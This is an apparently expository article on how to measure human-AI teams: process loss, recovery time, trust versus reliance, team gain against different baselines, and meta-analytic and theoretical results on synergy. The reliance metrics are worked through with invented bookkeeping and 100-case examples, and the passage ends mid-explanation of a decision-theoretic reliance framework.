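# Measuring human-AI teamwork: recovery from failure, responsibility and adaptation over time

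## What it means to measure a human-AI team

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems whose work on a shared goal depends on each other. A doctor who reads scans with a detection program may be part of such a team, and so may a programmer who hands part of a job to an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. The usual test of an AI system is a standalone benchmark, a set of tasks that the system does by itself, scored by how many it gets right. Researchers who study the whole team also assess whether anyone catches and repairs errors, who caused an outcome and who answers for it, and how the team's way of working changes over weeks or months.

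### What makes a group a team

A bookkeeper closes a small firm's accounts every month with an AI agent. The agent matches incoming payments to invoices and drafts the entries. The bookkeeper handles the payments the agent could not match, checks the drafts and files the result. Both parts of the work serve one goal, correct accounts by the fifth of the month, and each depends on the other. If the agent books a payment to the wrong customer, the bookkeeper's later work goes wrong too, and if she never tells the agent that a customer has changed its name, the agent will keep failing to match that customer's payments.

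A shared goal and mutual dependence distinguish a team from a collection of people and equipment. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the scientific bodies that advise the US government, illustrates the distinction with soldiers. An infantryman relies heavily on a helmet and a map, but they are tools, not team members. Several people who each report separately to the same officer and receive separate orders are not a team either.

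The National Academies gave a committee of eleven experts nine months to review the field, with military uses in mind, and much of the evidence they found concerned older kinds of automation. The report is now dated, but people still disagree about whether to call AI a "teammate." The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman had objected that the word misleads people about what software can do, and that "supertool" would make it clearer that the human is in control. The committee conceded that the AI systems it reviewed fell well short of being good teammates. It kept the word because armies already work with dogs and other animals, and because being on a team does not imply equal authority. For measurement, the word matters less than how the members depend on each other. When one member's output changes what the other has to do, separate scores for the two will not fully capture the team's performance.

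Researchers use the word "team" loosely, as *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) shows. It sorts 54 experiments from 53 papers by who leads, who talks to whom, whether members could swap roles, and how the work depends on each member. Dependence can be sequential (one acts, then the other), reciprocal (two members go back and forth) or intensive (everyone works as a unit). A fourth kind, pooled, where members contribute without interacting, appeared in none of the experiments. Five types of team appeared at least three times each.

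| Type | Experiments | Members | Dependence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | One person, one AI | Sequential | AI suggests a label for a picture, person decides |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more, different roles | Intensive | Human pilot and photographer with an AI navigator |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person, one AI, different roles | Reciprocal | Cooking game in which each controls different steps |
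| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person, one AI, same role | Reciprocal | Two-player side in a car-football game |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more, same role | Intensive | Three or four people and an AI agree on quiz answers |

A finding about shared leadership in the football game hardly applies to picture labelling, where the person is in charge throughout. Hughes and Habli also doubt that the AI in the largest group is more than a tool, since the person could do the whole task alone. If a team requires an AI with abilities of its own that people see as a teammate, 25 of the 54 experiments don't study teams. Their search covered only papers up to April 2025 that use the phrase "human-AI team", so the counts describe a research literature rather than how people work with AI today.

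The label "team" is no more dependable in a wider sample of papers. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers in full and found that only 20 specified who could see the AI's output. Without that detail, a reader cannot tell whether team members had the same information.

### Inputs, processes, states and outcomes

The input-process-outcome model is a standard way to analyze teams in team science, the study of how groups work together. *Embracing Complexity* (Mathieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2019) traces it to the psychologist Joseph McGrath, who proposed it in 1964. Inputs are what the team starts with, such as the members' skills and the structure of the task. Processes are what members do with and for one another as they work toward the result. Outcomes are the results that somebody values, including the quantity and quality of the work,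 what the members learned and whether they would work together again.

Researchers later noticed that much of the link between inputs and outcomes consists of states, such as trust between members or a shared understanding of how the job works. These states are not behaviour, but they grow out of experience and then shape what people do next. Researchers therefore added states to the model as a fourth element, alongside processes, between inputs and outcomes.

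Two bookkeeping teams show why all four matter. Each closes a month of 200 payments with no errors left in the accounts, so their outcomes are the same. In the first team, the agent drafts 12 wrong entries, and the bookkeeper checks everything and corrects all 12. In the second, the agent happens to draft all 200 correctly, and the bookkeeper approves them without opening them. The teams' inputs differ, since one agent was right 94% of the time and the other 100%. Their processes differ because only the first bookkeeper checks the entries, and the bookkeepers very likely differ in how much they trust their agents. A benchmark would rate the second agent higher, but an agent's score describes only one of the team's inputs.

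Evidence from human teams also suggests that a team's performance is a weak guide to how it works, and the reverse. Mathieu and colleagues collected average correlations from many earlier studies, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Performance had a correlation of 0.31 with team processes and 0.29 with trust within the team. Squaring these figures shows that processes are associated with about 10% of the variation in performance, and trust with about 8%. Trust was much more closely related to members' attitudes, such as satisfaction, with a correlation of 0.66.

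Those exact numbers may not apply to teams with an AI member. The National Academies committee thought it unclear whether models of human teams apply to them, and described an experiment that shows how those models might fail. Crews of two people and a software agent controlled a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. The software could exchange messages in a restricted form of English, but it did not anticipate what its teammates needed to know, so they had to ask, which delayed the work on each target. Then the people picked up the software's habits, and coordination broke down across the whole crew. Counting targets would have captured the delay without showing what caused it.

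### Process loss

If a team does worse than its members' abilities would allow, something went missing between them. The psychologist Ivan Steiner called this process loss in 1972. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, give the later form of his equation, which allows for gains too:

Actual performance = potential performance − process losses + process gains

A team's potential is what its members would achieve if they worked separately and someone combined their contributions in the best way. This depends on the kind of task. Suppose that on difficult entries a bookkeeper alone is right 80% of the time and an AI agent 90%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If one right answer is enough, and the team always recognises it, the team fails only when both are wrong, which happens 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the time, so its potential is 98%. If each has to get a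 separate part right, the potential is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

Suppose the team in the first case gets 91% right. Its net process loss is 7 percentage points, measured against its potential of 98%. It still beats the agent alone by one point, which is its team gain over the better member. A team can therefore fall well short of its potential and still do better than either member alone. The 98% is a generous estimate, because a person and an AI may well get the same unusual invoice wrong.

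Teams often lose performance because they fail to recognise the right answer when a member has found it. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 study of US Air Force crews, each with a pilot, a navigator and a low-ranking gunner, who had to solve a problem together. Crews failed to adopt the correct solution in one case out of ten when the pilot had found it beforehand, and in a third of cases when the gunner had.

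With generative AI, the loss can also come from having too much to check. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave three teams of four researchers 100 minutes and several AI tools to produce an empirical paper. All three teams reported that the tools produced material faster than the members could evaluate it together, and one team stopped using AI to design its experiment. The pilot had no comparison group without AI, so the deadline may explain the difficulty as much as the tools do. Nobody scored the papers independently, so the size of any loss is unknown.

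### Turning an idea into a number

Process loss, trust and recovery are constructs, the things researchers want to measure, rather than the numbers that represent them. Operationalising a construct means turning it into something people can observe and count. A measure is valid to the extent that it captures the construct and supports the conclusions people draw from it.

Recovery is the return of a team's performance after a failure, from detection to restored work. Its measured length depends on what counts as restored work and when the measurement starts. For example, say the agent starts booking one customer's payments to the wrong account at 9:00. The bookkeeper notices at 13:00, stops the agent and resumes correct booking by hand at 13:20. By 15:00 she has reversed the wrong entries. The recovery took 20 minutes if restored work means correct new entries, and two hours if it means correct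 accounts. Adding the four hours before she noticed the error brings the total to six hours.

According to the National Academies report, researchers who study automation often measure out-of-the-loop recovery time. A person is "out of the loop" when they have been supervising an automated system and have lost track of what it is doing, and recovery time is how long they need to take over again.

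Recovery time can be precise without showing how well a team recovered. The 20-minute figure overstates the recovery of a team that resumes work quickly but leaves the wrong entries in the books. Unnoticed failures are a worse problem because they produce no recovery time at all. A careless team that catches only the glaring errors, which are quick to fix, can therefore have a better average than a vigilant team that also finds the obscure ones. Anyone who uses the measure has to report the missed failures next to it.

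The National Academies committee judged that measures of a team's resilience were still at an early stage, and that researchers had not yet validated the many competing scales for trust. Some of that work has since begun. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), for example, develops and validates two questionnaires on how people perceive working with an AI. But questionnaires are slow, and AI developers want measures that run automatically on thousands of sessions. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) want the standard measures of a team to include recovery from mistakes. They also warn that a developer must know what a signal from usage logs measures before training a system to improve that signal.

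### Trust is not reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards the AI, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the AI's output, that is, whether they accept, change or reject it. Trust and reliance can differ, so a high trust score does not show that people use the AI's output, or that they use it wisely. One bookkeeper may think highly of her AI agent and still check every entry because the auditor insists, while another distrusts hers but approves everything minutes before a deadline.

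Shi and colleagues point out that "trust" in the literature may refer to one person's reliance on an AI, confidence among the human teammates, or confidence in the institution that runs the system.

Reliance looks easier to measure because it leaves traces. FRAME, the evaluation method in *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), logs whether people used or ignored the AI, overrode its recommendations or went back to their old way of working. But logs have gaps. In the research sprint, silent observers were supposed to mark each exchange with an AI tool as accepted, modified, rejected or unresolved. Of 33 exchanges, they marked one as accepted and five as modified, and left 27 blank. The blanks establish only that the record is incomplete. Sankaran and Banerjee do not conclude from them that the teams accepted most of the output without checking it, because people may have decided privately or the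 observers may have been too busy to write.

### Where the measures come from

Four fields supply most of the tools. Team science contributes the model of inputs, processes, states and outcomes, and measures of communication, coordination and adaptation. *Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams* (Stowers, Brady and colleagues, 2021) treats these three skills as useful in any team. Human factors, the discipline that fits machines to the people who operate them, contributes measures of recovery time, mental workload and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on. Social psychology contributes the comparison between a group and its separate members, and the study of how people assign credit and blame. Decision science provides a standard for judging reliance on advice, which is whether accepting it was the right choice given what the person could know at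 the time.

### What finishing the task leaves open

The bookkeeper and her agent closed the accounts on time, but that leaves three questions open. The first is what happens after a failure. A month in which nothing broke offers no evidence on this, and a run of good months can mislead, because the team with the best ordinary results may be the least able to recover. The National Academies report describes a pattern from automation research called the lumberjack effect. More automation improves performance while the system works, but it also makes people more dependent on the system, and performance may suffer more when the system fails.

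Responsibility has two parts. Causal responsibility is the share of an outcome that a member's actions brought about, and attributed responsibility is the share of credit or blame that people assign to that member. The 200 correct entries look the same whether the bookkeeper corrected 12 of them or none. If a wrong tax return goes out, her signature is on it, but we can't tell from the finished job whether she had any real chance of spotting the agent's mistake.

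The third question is how the team changes over time. Adaptation is a lasting change in how a team works, made in response to experience or new conditions. One month's result cannot show it, and even a year of results may not. Suppose the bookkeeper spends half as long checking in December as she did in January, and the accounts are correct in both months. She may have learned where the agent tends to make mistakes and now check only there, or she may just be checking less carefully.

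## Does the team do better than its members?

Team gain is the team's performance minus a baseline, which can be the performance of the person alone, the AI alone, or the better of the two. A team achieves synergy if it beats the better of the two. The same team can show a gain against one baseline and a loss against another, so a claim that AI improved performance means little without the baseline.

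### One team, three baselines

Take an invented example in which a person and an AI each work through the same 100 cases separately.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 60 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 20 | 10 |

Out of 100 cases, the person alone gets 70 right and the AI alone gets 80. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would get 90, because both are wrong in the other 10. When the two work together and the person makes the final decision, they get 76.

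The team scores 6 points higher than the person alone but 4 points lower than the AI alone. It has no synergy, because it does worse than its better member, the AI. A manager would therefore give her staff the AI, but she would not add a person to an AI that already does the job, at least if accuracy is all she cares about.

The team lost its points in the disagreements. Assume it gets all 60 cases right where both members were right, and none of the 10 where both were wrong. It must then have settled 16 of the 30 disagreements correctly. Tossing a coin would settle about 15, and always siding with the AI would settle 20. If q is the share of disagreements that the team settles correctly, then

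Team score = 60 + 30q

and the team beats the AI only if q is above two thirds. This team managed 53%.

Real experiments show the same reversals. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The team scored 14 points higher than people alone but 4 points lower than the AI. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%, so the team beat every baseline.

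Whether AI assistance appears to help a team can depend on the comparison group. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, 288 researchers in 103 teams tried to reproduce published social science results. Some teams worked without AI, some with its assistance, and some only guided an AI that did the checking. The AI-assisted teams did far better than the AI-led ones, but teams without AI reproduced just as many results as the assisted teams and found 0.7 more major errors per team. The published version, *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026), reports no measurable advantage from AI assistance.

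The right baseline depends on the alternatives. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the person alone as a baseline where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If an organisation is free to use either member alone, it should compare the team with the better of the two.

### The average across many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues ran a meta-analysis, statistically combining the results of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They started with 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. Those papers contained 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes.

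They measured effect size with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and dividing by it puts results measured as accuracy, error or quality on one scale. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

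| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| … when the AI was stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| … when the person was stronger alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

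AI helped people on average, but the teams still did worse than their better member. The loss was clear in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, where people produce open-ended content such as text or images, there appeared to be a gain, but with only 34 effect sizes, it could be zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was still statistically significant.

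Which member was stronger mattered more. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to listen to it. The baseline probably contributes too. A person who is stronger than the AI starts at the baseline, so any good advice lifts the team above it, while a weaker person starts below it and has to defer to the AI a good deal just to reach it.

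The average is a poor forecast for any particular team. Nearly 98% of the variation in the synergy results came from real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error. Most experiments gave both members the whole decision to make. Only three divided the work into separate parts in advance, and they showed a small gain that could easily be due to chance. The meta-analysis also left out tasks that one of the members cannot do alone, where a team might be most useful.

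Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In October 2026 the same researchers published a follow-up on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The results, from 1,955 effect sizes in 420 papers, were much the same as before. Teams did better than the person alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (−0.35). Removing outlying experiments shrinks that loss to −0.20.

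The second of those figures rests on far less evidence. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, about 9%, come with a score for the AI alone, so most experiments on generative AI cannot show whether the AI would have done better without the person. The extracted data may also contain mistakes, since the researchers themselves checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage. Dividing the work may help. Teams that did so, for example by giving the person and the AI different subtasks, did better against both baselines, but this is a correlation across studies, and those teams may have differed in other ways.

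### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues, a group led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, think the 2024 result understates how well human-AI teams can do. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (September 2026), they went back to the same 74 studies and recorded whether participants could learn from experience.

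In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and were not told the correct answer after each case. They therefore had little way of finding out how good the AI was, or how good they were themselves. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback after each case.

In the 100-case example, a person who gets feedback on the right answer after each case may notice that the AI is right in two out of three disagreements. If she then always sides with it, the team's score rises from 76 to 80, which matches the AI's. To get past 80, she has to learn which kinds of case the AI gets wrong, and an explanation of its answer might help her recognise them.

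Berger and colleagues compared studies with and without feedback, again measuring the team against the better of the two.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

When the AI gave explanations, feedback was associated with an improvement of 0.60, with a 97% probability that the true difference is positive. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. The researchers conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against what turned out to be true.

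This is a good hypothesis, but the evidence for it is still thin. The +0.30 comes from 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. There is better evidence that teams do worse than their better member when the AI gives explanations and nobody learns the outcome. None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so those that offered it may have differed in other ways, although the direction of the result held when the researchers adjusted for each of the factors in the original meta-analysis. Three datasets that recorded every case also provide some direct evidence of learning. In these, participants increasingly sided with a better-performing AI over time, provided they had informative signals to learn from.

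The reanalysis doesn't refute the original average, but suggests that it describes people who have just started working with an AI and never learn how their decisions turned out. Those conditions exist in some workplaces but not others. A radiologist, for example, may learn months later whether a shadow was a tumour, or never. Stefan Herzog, one of the study's leaders, points out in Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) that generative AI doesn't automatically provide this feedback. A chatbot's answers can be wrong, so they don't count as independent feedback.

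### When a team can beat its better member

If a team only chooses between its members' answers, its score is limited by how often the members make the same mistakes and how well the team can tell who is right when they disagree. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) expresses these limits as mathematical bounds.

The error correlation measures how much the person and the AI make mistakes on the same cases. It is 0 if the AI is equally likely to fail whether the person is right or wrong, and it rises as more of their errors fall on the same cases. In the 100-case example it is about 0.22. The next table keeps the person at 70 and the AI at 80 and changes only how much their errors overlap.

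| Error correlation | Both wrong | Only person right | Only AI right | Perfect chooser scores | Disagreements to settle correctly to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 14 | 24 | 94 | over 63% |
| 0.22 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 90 | over 67% |
| 0.49 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 85 | over 75% |
| 0.76 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 80 | impossible |

As the person's and the AI's errors overlap more, the team has less to gain and must be better at telling whose answer is right to gain it. In the last row, the person is never right when the AI is wrong, so no way of choosing between their answers can beat the AI alone.

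The last column is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. To do better than the AI alone, a team has to settle more than that share correctly, because always siding with the AI would achieve the same result. The team therefore needs some sign of who is right in a given case, which in this theory is confidence. Metacognitive sensitivity is the degree to which a member is more confident when right than when wrong. If the person and the AI are equally sure of everything, their confidence can't help settle a disagreement.

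Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that the two limits interact. As the error correlation rises, a larger share of the disagreements are cases in which both members are unsure, and choosing between their answers gets closer to a coin toss. Above a threshold correlation, no rule based on the two answers and confidence levels can beat the better member. For two equally accurate members who do little better than chance, the threshold is roughly their accuracy. Two members who are each right 55% of the time could gain from working together only if their error correlation were below about 0.55.

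That shortcut does not work for accurate partners, although the paper applies it to a pair who are each right 80% of the time. For such a pair, the fuller formula gives a threshold of 3.2, which is meaningless because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The paper notes that for accurate or unequal partners, the threshold also depends on how informative their confidence is. The counting in the table does not rely on this approximation and holds for any two members, as long as the team picks one of their answers.

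A developer could improve a team without making the AI more accurate, by building one that makes different mistakes from its users or signals its uncertainty more reliably. The bounds don't cover conversation. A person and an AI who talk a problem through may reach an answer neither had at the start, so they could solve some of the 10 cases that even a perfect chooser would get wrong.

### What conversation can add

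Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, looked for such gains in ChatBench, an existing dataset of 667 people's answers to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine more with a randomly assigned chatbot, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

Comparing average scores would not distinguish able people from people who were given easy questions. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a person's ability and a question's difficulty together. In the simplest version, the chance of a right answer depends on ability minus difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, rises towards 100% as ability exceeds difficulty, and falls towards 0% as difficulty exceeds ability.

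They gave each person two abilities, θ (theta) for working alone and κ (kappa) for working with the AI. Each question has a difficulty β (beta) for people alone, and an adjustment γ (gamma) for how much harder or easier it is with AI. The model is then

Alone: P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

With AI: P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(κ − (β + γ)))

Suppose a person has θ = 0 and κ = 1, and a question has β = 0.5 and γ = −0.2. When she works alone, θ − β = −0.5, which gives her a 38% chance of answering correctly. With the AI, κ − (β + γ) = 0.7, which gives her a 67% chance. On an easy question with β = −2 and the same γ, her chance rises from 88% to 96%. Her boost from working with the AI, κ − θ, is the same on both questions, but she had less room to improve on the easy one.

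Three answers are very few for estimating a person's θ, so the model pulls each estimate towards the average for the whole group. Its conclusions therefore apply to the 667 people as a population, and it can't reliably rank individuals.

On average, working with Llama raised people's chance of a right answer by 16 percentage points, and working with GPT-4o raised it by 24. Riedl and Weidmann call this improvement synergy, but they measure it against the person alone. The stricter definition compares the team with its better member. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, so adding 24 points to the human score puts the team at roughly 80%, about 8 or 9 points above GPT-4o alone. Llama alone got only 39%, so the person was the better member and the gain is still 16 points.

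To check whether people had simply copied the AI's answers, the researchers looked at questions the AI could not solve alone. People still did better on these with the AI than without it. The improvement was 0.80 on the model's scale, enough to raise a 40% chance of a right answer to about 60%. People who worked well with the AI on questions it could solve also tended to do so on questions it couldn't, with a correlation of 0.80.

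Riedl and Weidmann then applied a version of the method to older data in which 1,621 people received an AI's recommendation and an explanation but could not reply. The team did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong, which makes it less likely that the method finds gains in any data it is applied to. The older data come from one of the ten studies with outcome feedback in the Max Planck reanalysis, and teams in that study had on average done better than either member alone. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample from a larger pool, that advantage remained for classifying reviews but not for logic questions from a law school admission test.

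Comparing the two datasets doesn't isolate the effect of conversation, because the tasks, people and AI systems all differed. But a stricter test within ChatBench supports the idea. On questions that both the person and the AI would probably get wrong alone, teams beat the more accurate partner by 4.6 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 8.1.

Skill at working alone (θ) and skill at working with AI (κ) overlapped only partly. Their correlation was 0.34 in the full data and 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, whose ability the researchers could measure more precisely. People who tailored their messages to what the AI seemed to know did better when working with it, but not when working alone. The researchers scored this tailoring from the messages, so the score may partly reflect good prompting.

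Both chatbots date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. A current model would probably answer most of these questions correctly by itself, leaving a human partner little to add. The comparison between the two chatbots is the finding least affected by their age. They were 32 points apart when they worked alone, but about 6 points apart when each worked with a person.

### When the AI is far stronger than the person

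Suppose the AI in the 100-case example improves to 98 right answers while the person stays at 70. The person would avoid one of the AI's two mistakes. They now disagree in 30 cases, and the AI is right in 29 of them. To beat the AI, the person has to overrule it in the one disagreement where it is wrong and accept its answer in the other 29. Wrongly overruling the AI once cancels the gain, and doing so twice leaves the team worse than the AI alone.

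The gain over the person is a poor measure of teamwork here. If this team scored 90, it would be 20 points better than the person and 8 points worse than the AI. A large gain over the person can come from a good AI even when the teamwork is poor.

The person can still contribute information. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define the value of a partner's information as how much better a perfectly rational decision-maker could do with both the AI's and the person's decisions than with the AI's alone. This difference is the most the person could add, however well the team works together. A doctor who knows something about a patient that is missing from the records can help a much more accurate AI, but one who reads the same records less well probably cannot.

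These researchers also gave people AI models that had different amounts of information the people lacked, and the models with more of it improved the team's results more. An MIT study described in WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (2026) found that even a very capable AI does not help if it repeats what the person already knows. The AI can make the decision worse if the person doesn't notice the repetition.

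Accuracy may also be the wrong thing to maximise. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person can be worth including if she prevents rare but very costly errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. Suppose the AI makes two mistakes in 100 cases, one costing $10,000 and the other $10. A person who catches the expensive mistake but introduces five new $10 ones lowers the score from 98 to 94, but cuts the cost of errors from $10,010 to $60.

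### Comparing an AI with a human teammate

People in organisations often work together, so the alternative to a person with an AI may be two people without one. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They randomly assigned professionals to work on real product innovation problems either alone or with a colleague, and either with or without AI. The working paper covers 776 people, and the 2026 version covers 791.

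Comparing individuals with and without AI shows what AI adds to one person, and comparing pairs with and without it shows what AI adds to two. If, hypothetically, AI raised individuals' scores from 50 to 58 points and pairs' scores from 56 to 60, the smaller gain for pairs would suggest that the AI and the colleague partly supply the same thing. Comparing individuals who have AI with pairs who don't shows whether an AI can stand in for a colleague.

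In that last comparison, individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. This result is more useful to a company staffing a project than another comparison of individuals with and without AI. It does not establish synergy, because the study did not test the AI alone, and the AI's own proposals might have scored as well as those from individuals using it. Equal performance also does not make the AI equivalent to a colleague in other respects. The researchers treated sharing expertise and social engagement as separate outcomes because people also work together for those reasons.

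## When do people accept or reject what the AI says?

A team's score does not show how the person used the AI's advice, so researchers record the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer. Once they know the right answer, they can sort every case by whether the first answer was right, whether the advice was right and whether the person switched.

In the 100-case example, the person alone got 70 right, the AI alone 80 and the team 76. Suppose she switched to the AI's answer in 12 of the 20 cases where only the AI was right, and in 6 of the 10 where only she was right. For simplicity, each case has two possible answers, and she always keeps her answer when it matches the AI's.

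| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Cases | What she did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Kept an answer they shared |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | Took good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Refused good advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Kept her right answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Gave up her right answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Kept an answer they shared |

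Her final answer is right in 60 + 12 + 4 = 76 cases.

A person's reliance on an AI can be measured only when their first answer differs from the AI's advice. When the two match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply agreed with it, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. Older measures ignore this problem and use only the advice and the final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the older approach and ten used a newer one, introduced in 2023, that counts only disagreements.

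### Five measures from the same cases

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting wrong advice | Final answers that match wrong advice ÷ cases where the AI is wrong | 16 / 20 = 80% |
| Changing a right answer to a wrong one | Switches from right to wrong ÷ all cases | 6 / 100 = 6% |
| Correctly taking advice | Good advice taken ÷ (good advice taken + good advice refused) | 12 / (12 + 8) = 60% |
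| Correctly keeping one's own answer | Right answers kept ÷ (right answers kept + right answers given up) | 4 / (4 + 6) = 40% |
| Regret | (Cases where either was right − cases where the final answer is right) ÷ all cases | (90 − 76) / 100 = 14% |

The third and fourth measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, count only cases where the person and the AI disagreed and one of them was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses these measures. Regret compares the team with a perfect chooser, who always picks the right answer if either member has it. The 14 lost cases are the 8 in which she rejected good advice plus the 6 in which she gave up her own right answer.

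Two studies can report very different rates of "overreliance" for identical behaviour if they use different denominators. She accepted the AI's wrong advice in 16 of 20 cases (80%), but in 10 of those 16 she had already made the same mistake herself. The other 6 were harmful switches, which make up 6% of all cases but 60% of the cases in which she was right and the AI was wrong.

When answers are numerical, people can move part of the way towards the AI's answer. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice, which is the distance the person moved divided by the distance between their first answer and the AI's. If someone first estimates 100, the AI says 140 and they settle on 130, the weight is 30 / 40 = 0.75. Like a switching rate, this measure does not show whether moving was a good idea.

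### What a log can supply

Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, sorts measures like these into four families and gives formulas for most of them. The paper proposes a framework for judging whether people are ready to work with an AI, based on records of what they did rather than how much they say they trust it. It does not test the framework on data.

| Family | Question | Examples | Data needed besides the three answers and the right one |
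|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | What happened? | Team gain, regret | None |
| Reliance and interaction | How did people use the AI? | Accepting wrong advice, harmful switches, time taken to confirm or override | Timestamps, for the time taken |
| Safety and harm | What went wrong? | Right answers lost after AI advice, near misses, cases passed to a supervisor | Risk labels for near misses, records of referrals and reversals |
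| Learning and readiness | What changed over time? | Match between confidence and correctness, retention, transfer to new tasks | Reported confidence, repeated sessions or a second task |

An ordinary log can supply most of the first two families if the system makes people enter an answer before they see the advice. The right answer is often harder to get. When it arrives late or costs a lot, Lee suggests checking a sample of cases or tracking substitutes, such as how often people disagree with the AI. These substitutes can reveal a change worth investigating, but they can't show who was right.

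The families overlap more than the table shows. "AI-harm", in the safety family, has the same formula as the reliance family's measure of right answers changed to wrong ones, so the example scores 6% on both. "AI-help", the share of cases that went from wrong to right, is 12%. Subtracting AI-harm from AI-help gives the team's gain over the person alone, 6 points. A dashboard with all of these numbers would therefore contain less independent evidence than it appears to.

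The reliance slope is the rate of accepting right advice minus the rate of accepting wrong advice. A higher value is supposed to mean that the person is better at telling right advice from wrong. In the example, the slope is 72/80 − 16/20, or 10 percentage points. But when the person in the example disagreed with the AI, she followed right and wrong advice equally often, 60% of the time in each case. The 10 points come entirely from cases where she and the AI agreed from the start.

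The calibration gap is meant to show how well people's confidence matches their results, but the formula as written can reward overconfidence. It averages the distance between stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Someone who is right 70% of the time and always says "70% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but her gap is 0.42. If she always said "100% sure", it would fall to 0.30. A better check is to group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy.

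### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

A team that does better than the person but worse than the AI can appear to rely on the AI both too little and too much. Its overall performance suggests too little, but when researchers examine such teams case by case, they often find that most of the damage came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traces this contradiction to a definition of reliance that mixes how often people follow the AI with whether they follow it in the right cases.

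The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person sides with the AI. The person in the example does so in 18 of 30 disagreements, or 60%. If she always chose correctly, she would side with the AI in 20, or 67%, so she relies on it slightly too little.

To measure how much this lowers her score, we can compare her with a hypothetical person who also sides with the AI 18 times but picks the best 18 cases. The hypothetical person would be right in all 18, and would keep their own answer in the other 12 and be right in 10 of them, for a total of 60 + 18 + 10 = 88. The framework then uses four scores: R = 90 for the ideal chooser, Rₘ = 88 for the best chooser with her level of reliance, B = 76 for what the team achieved, and R₀ = 80 for the better member alone.

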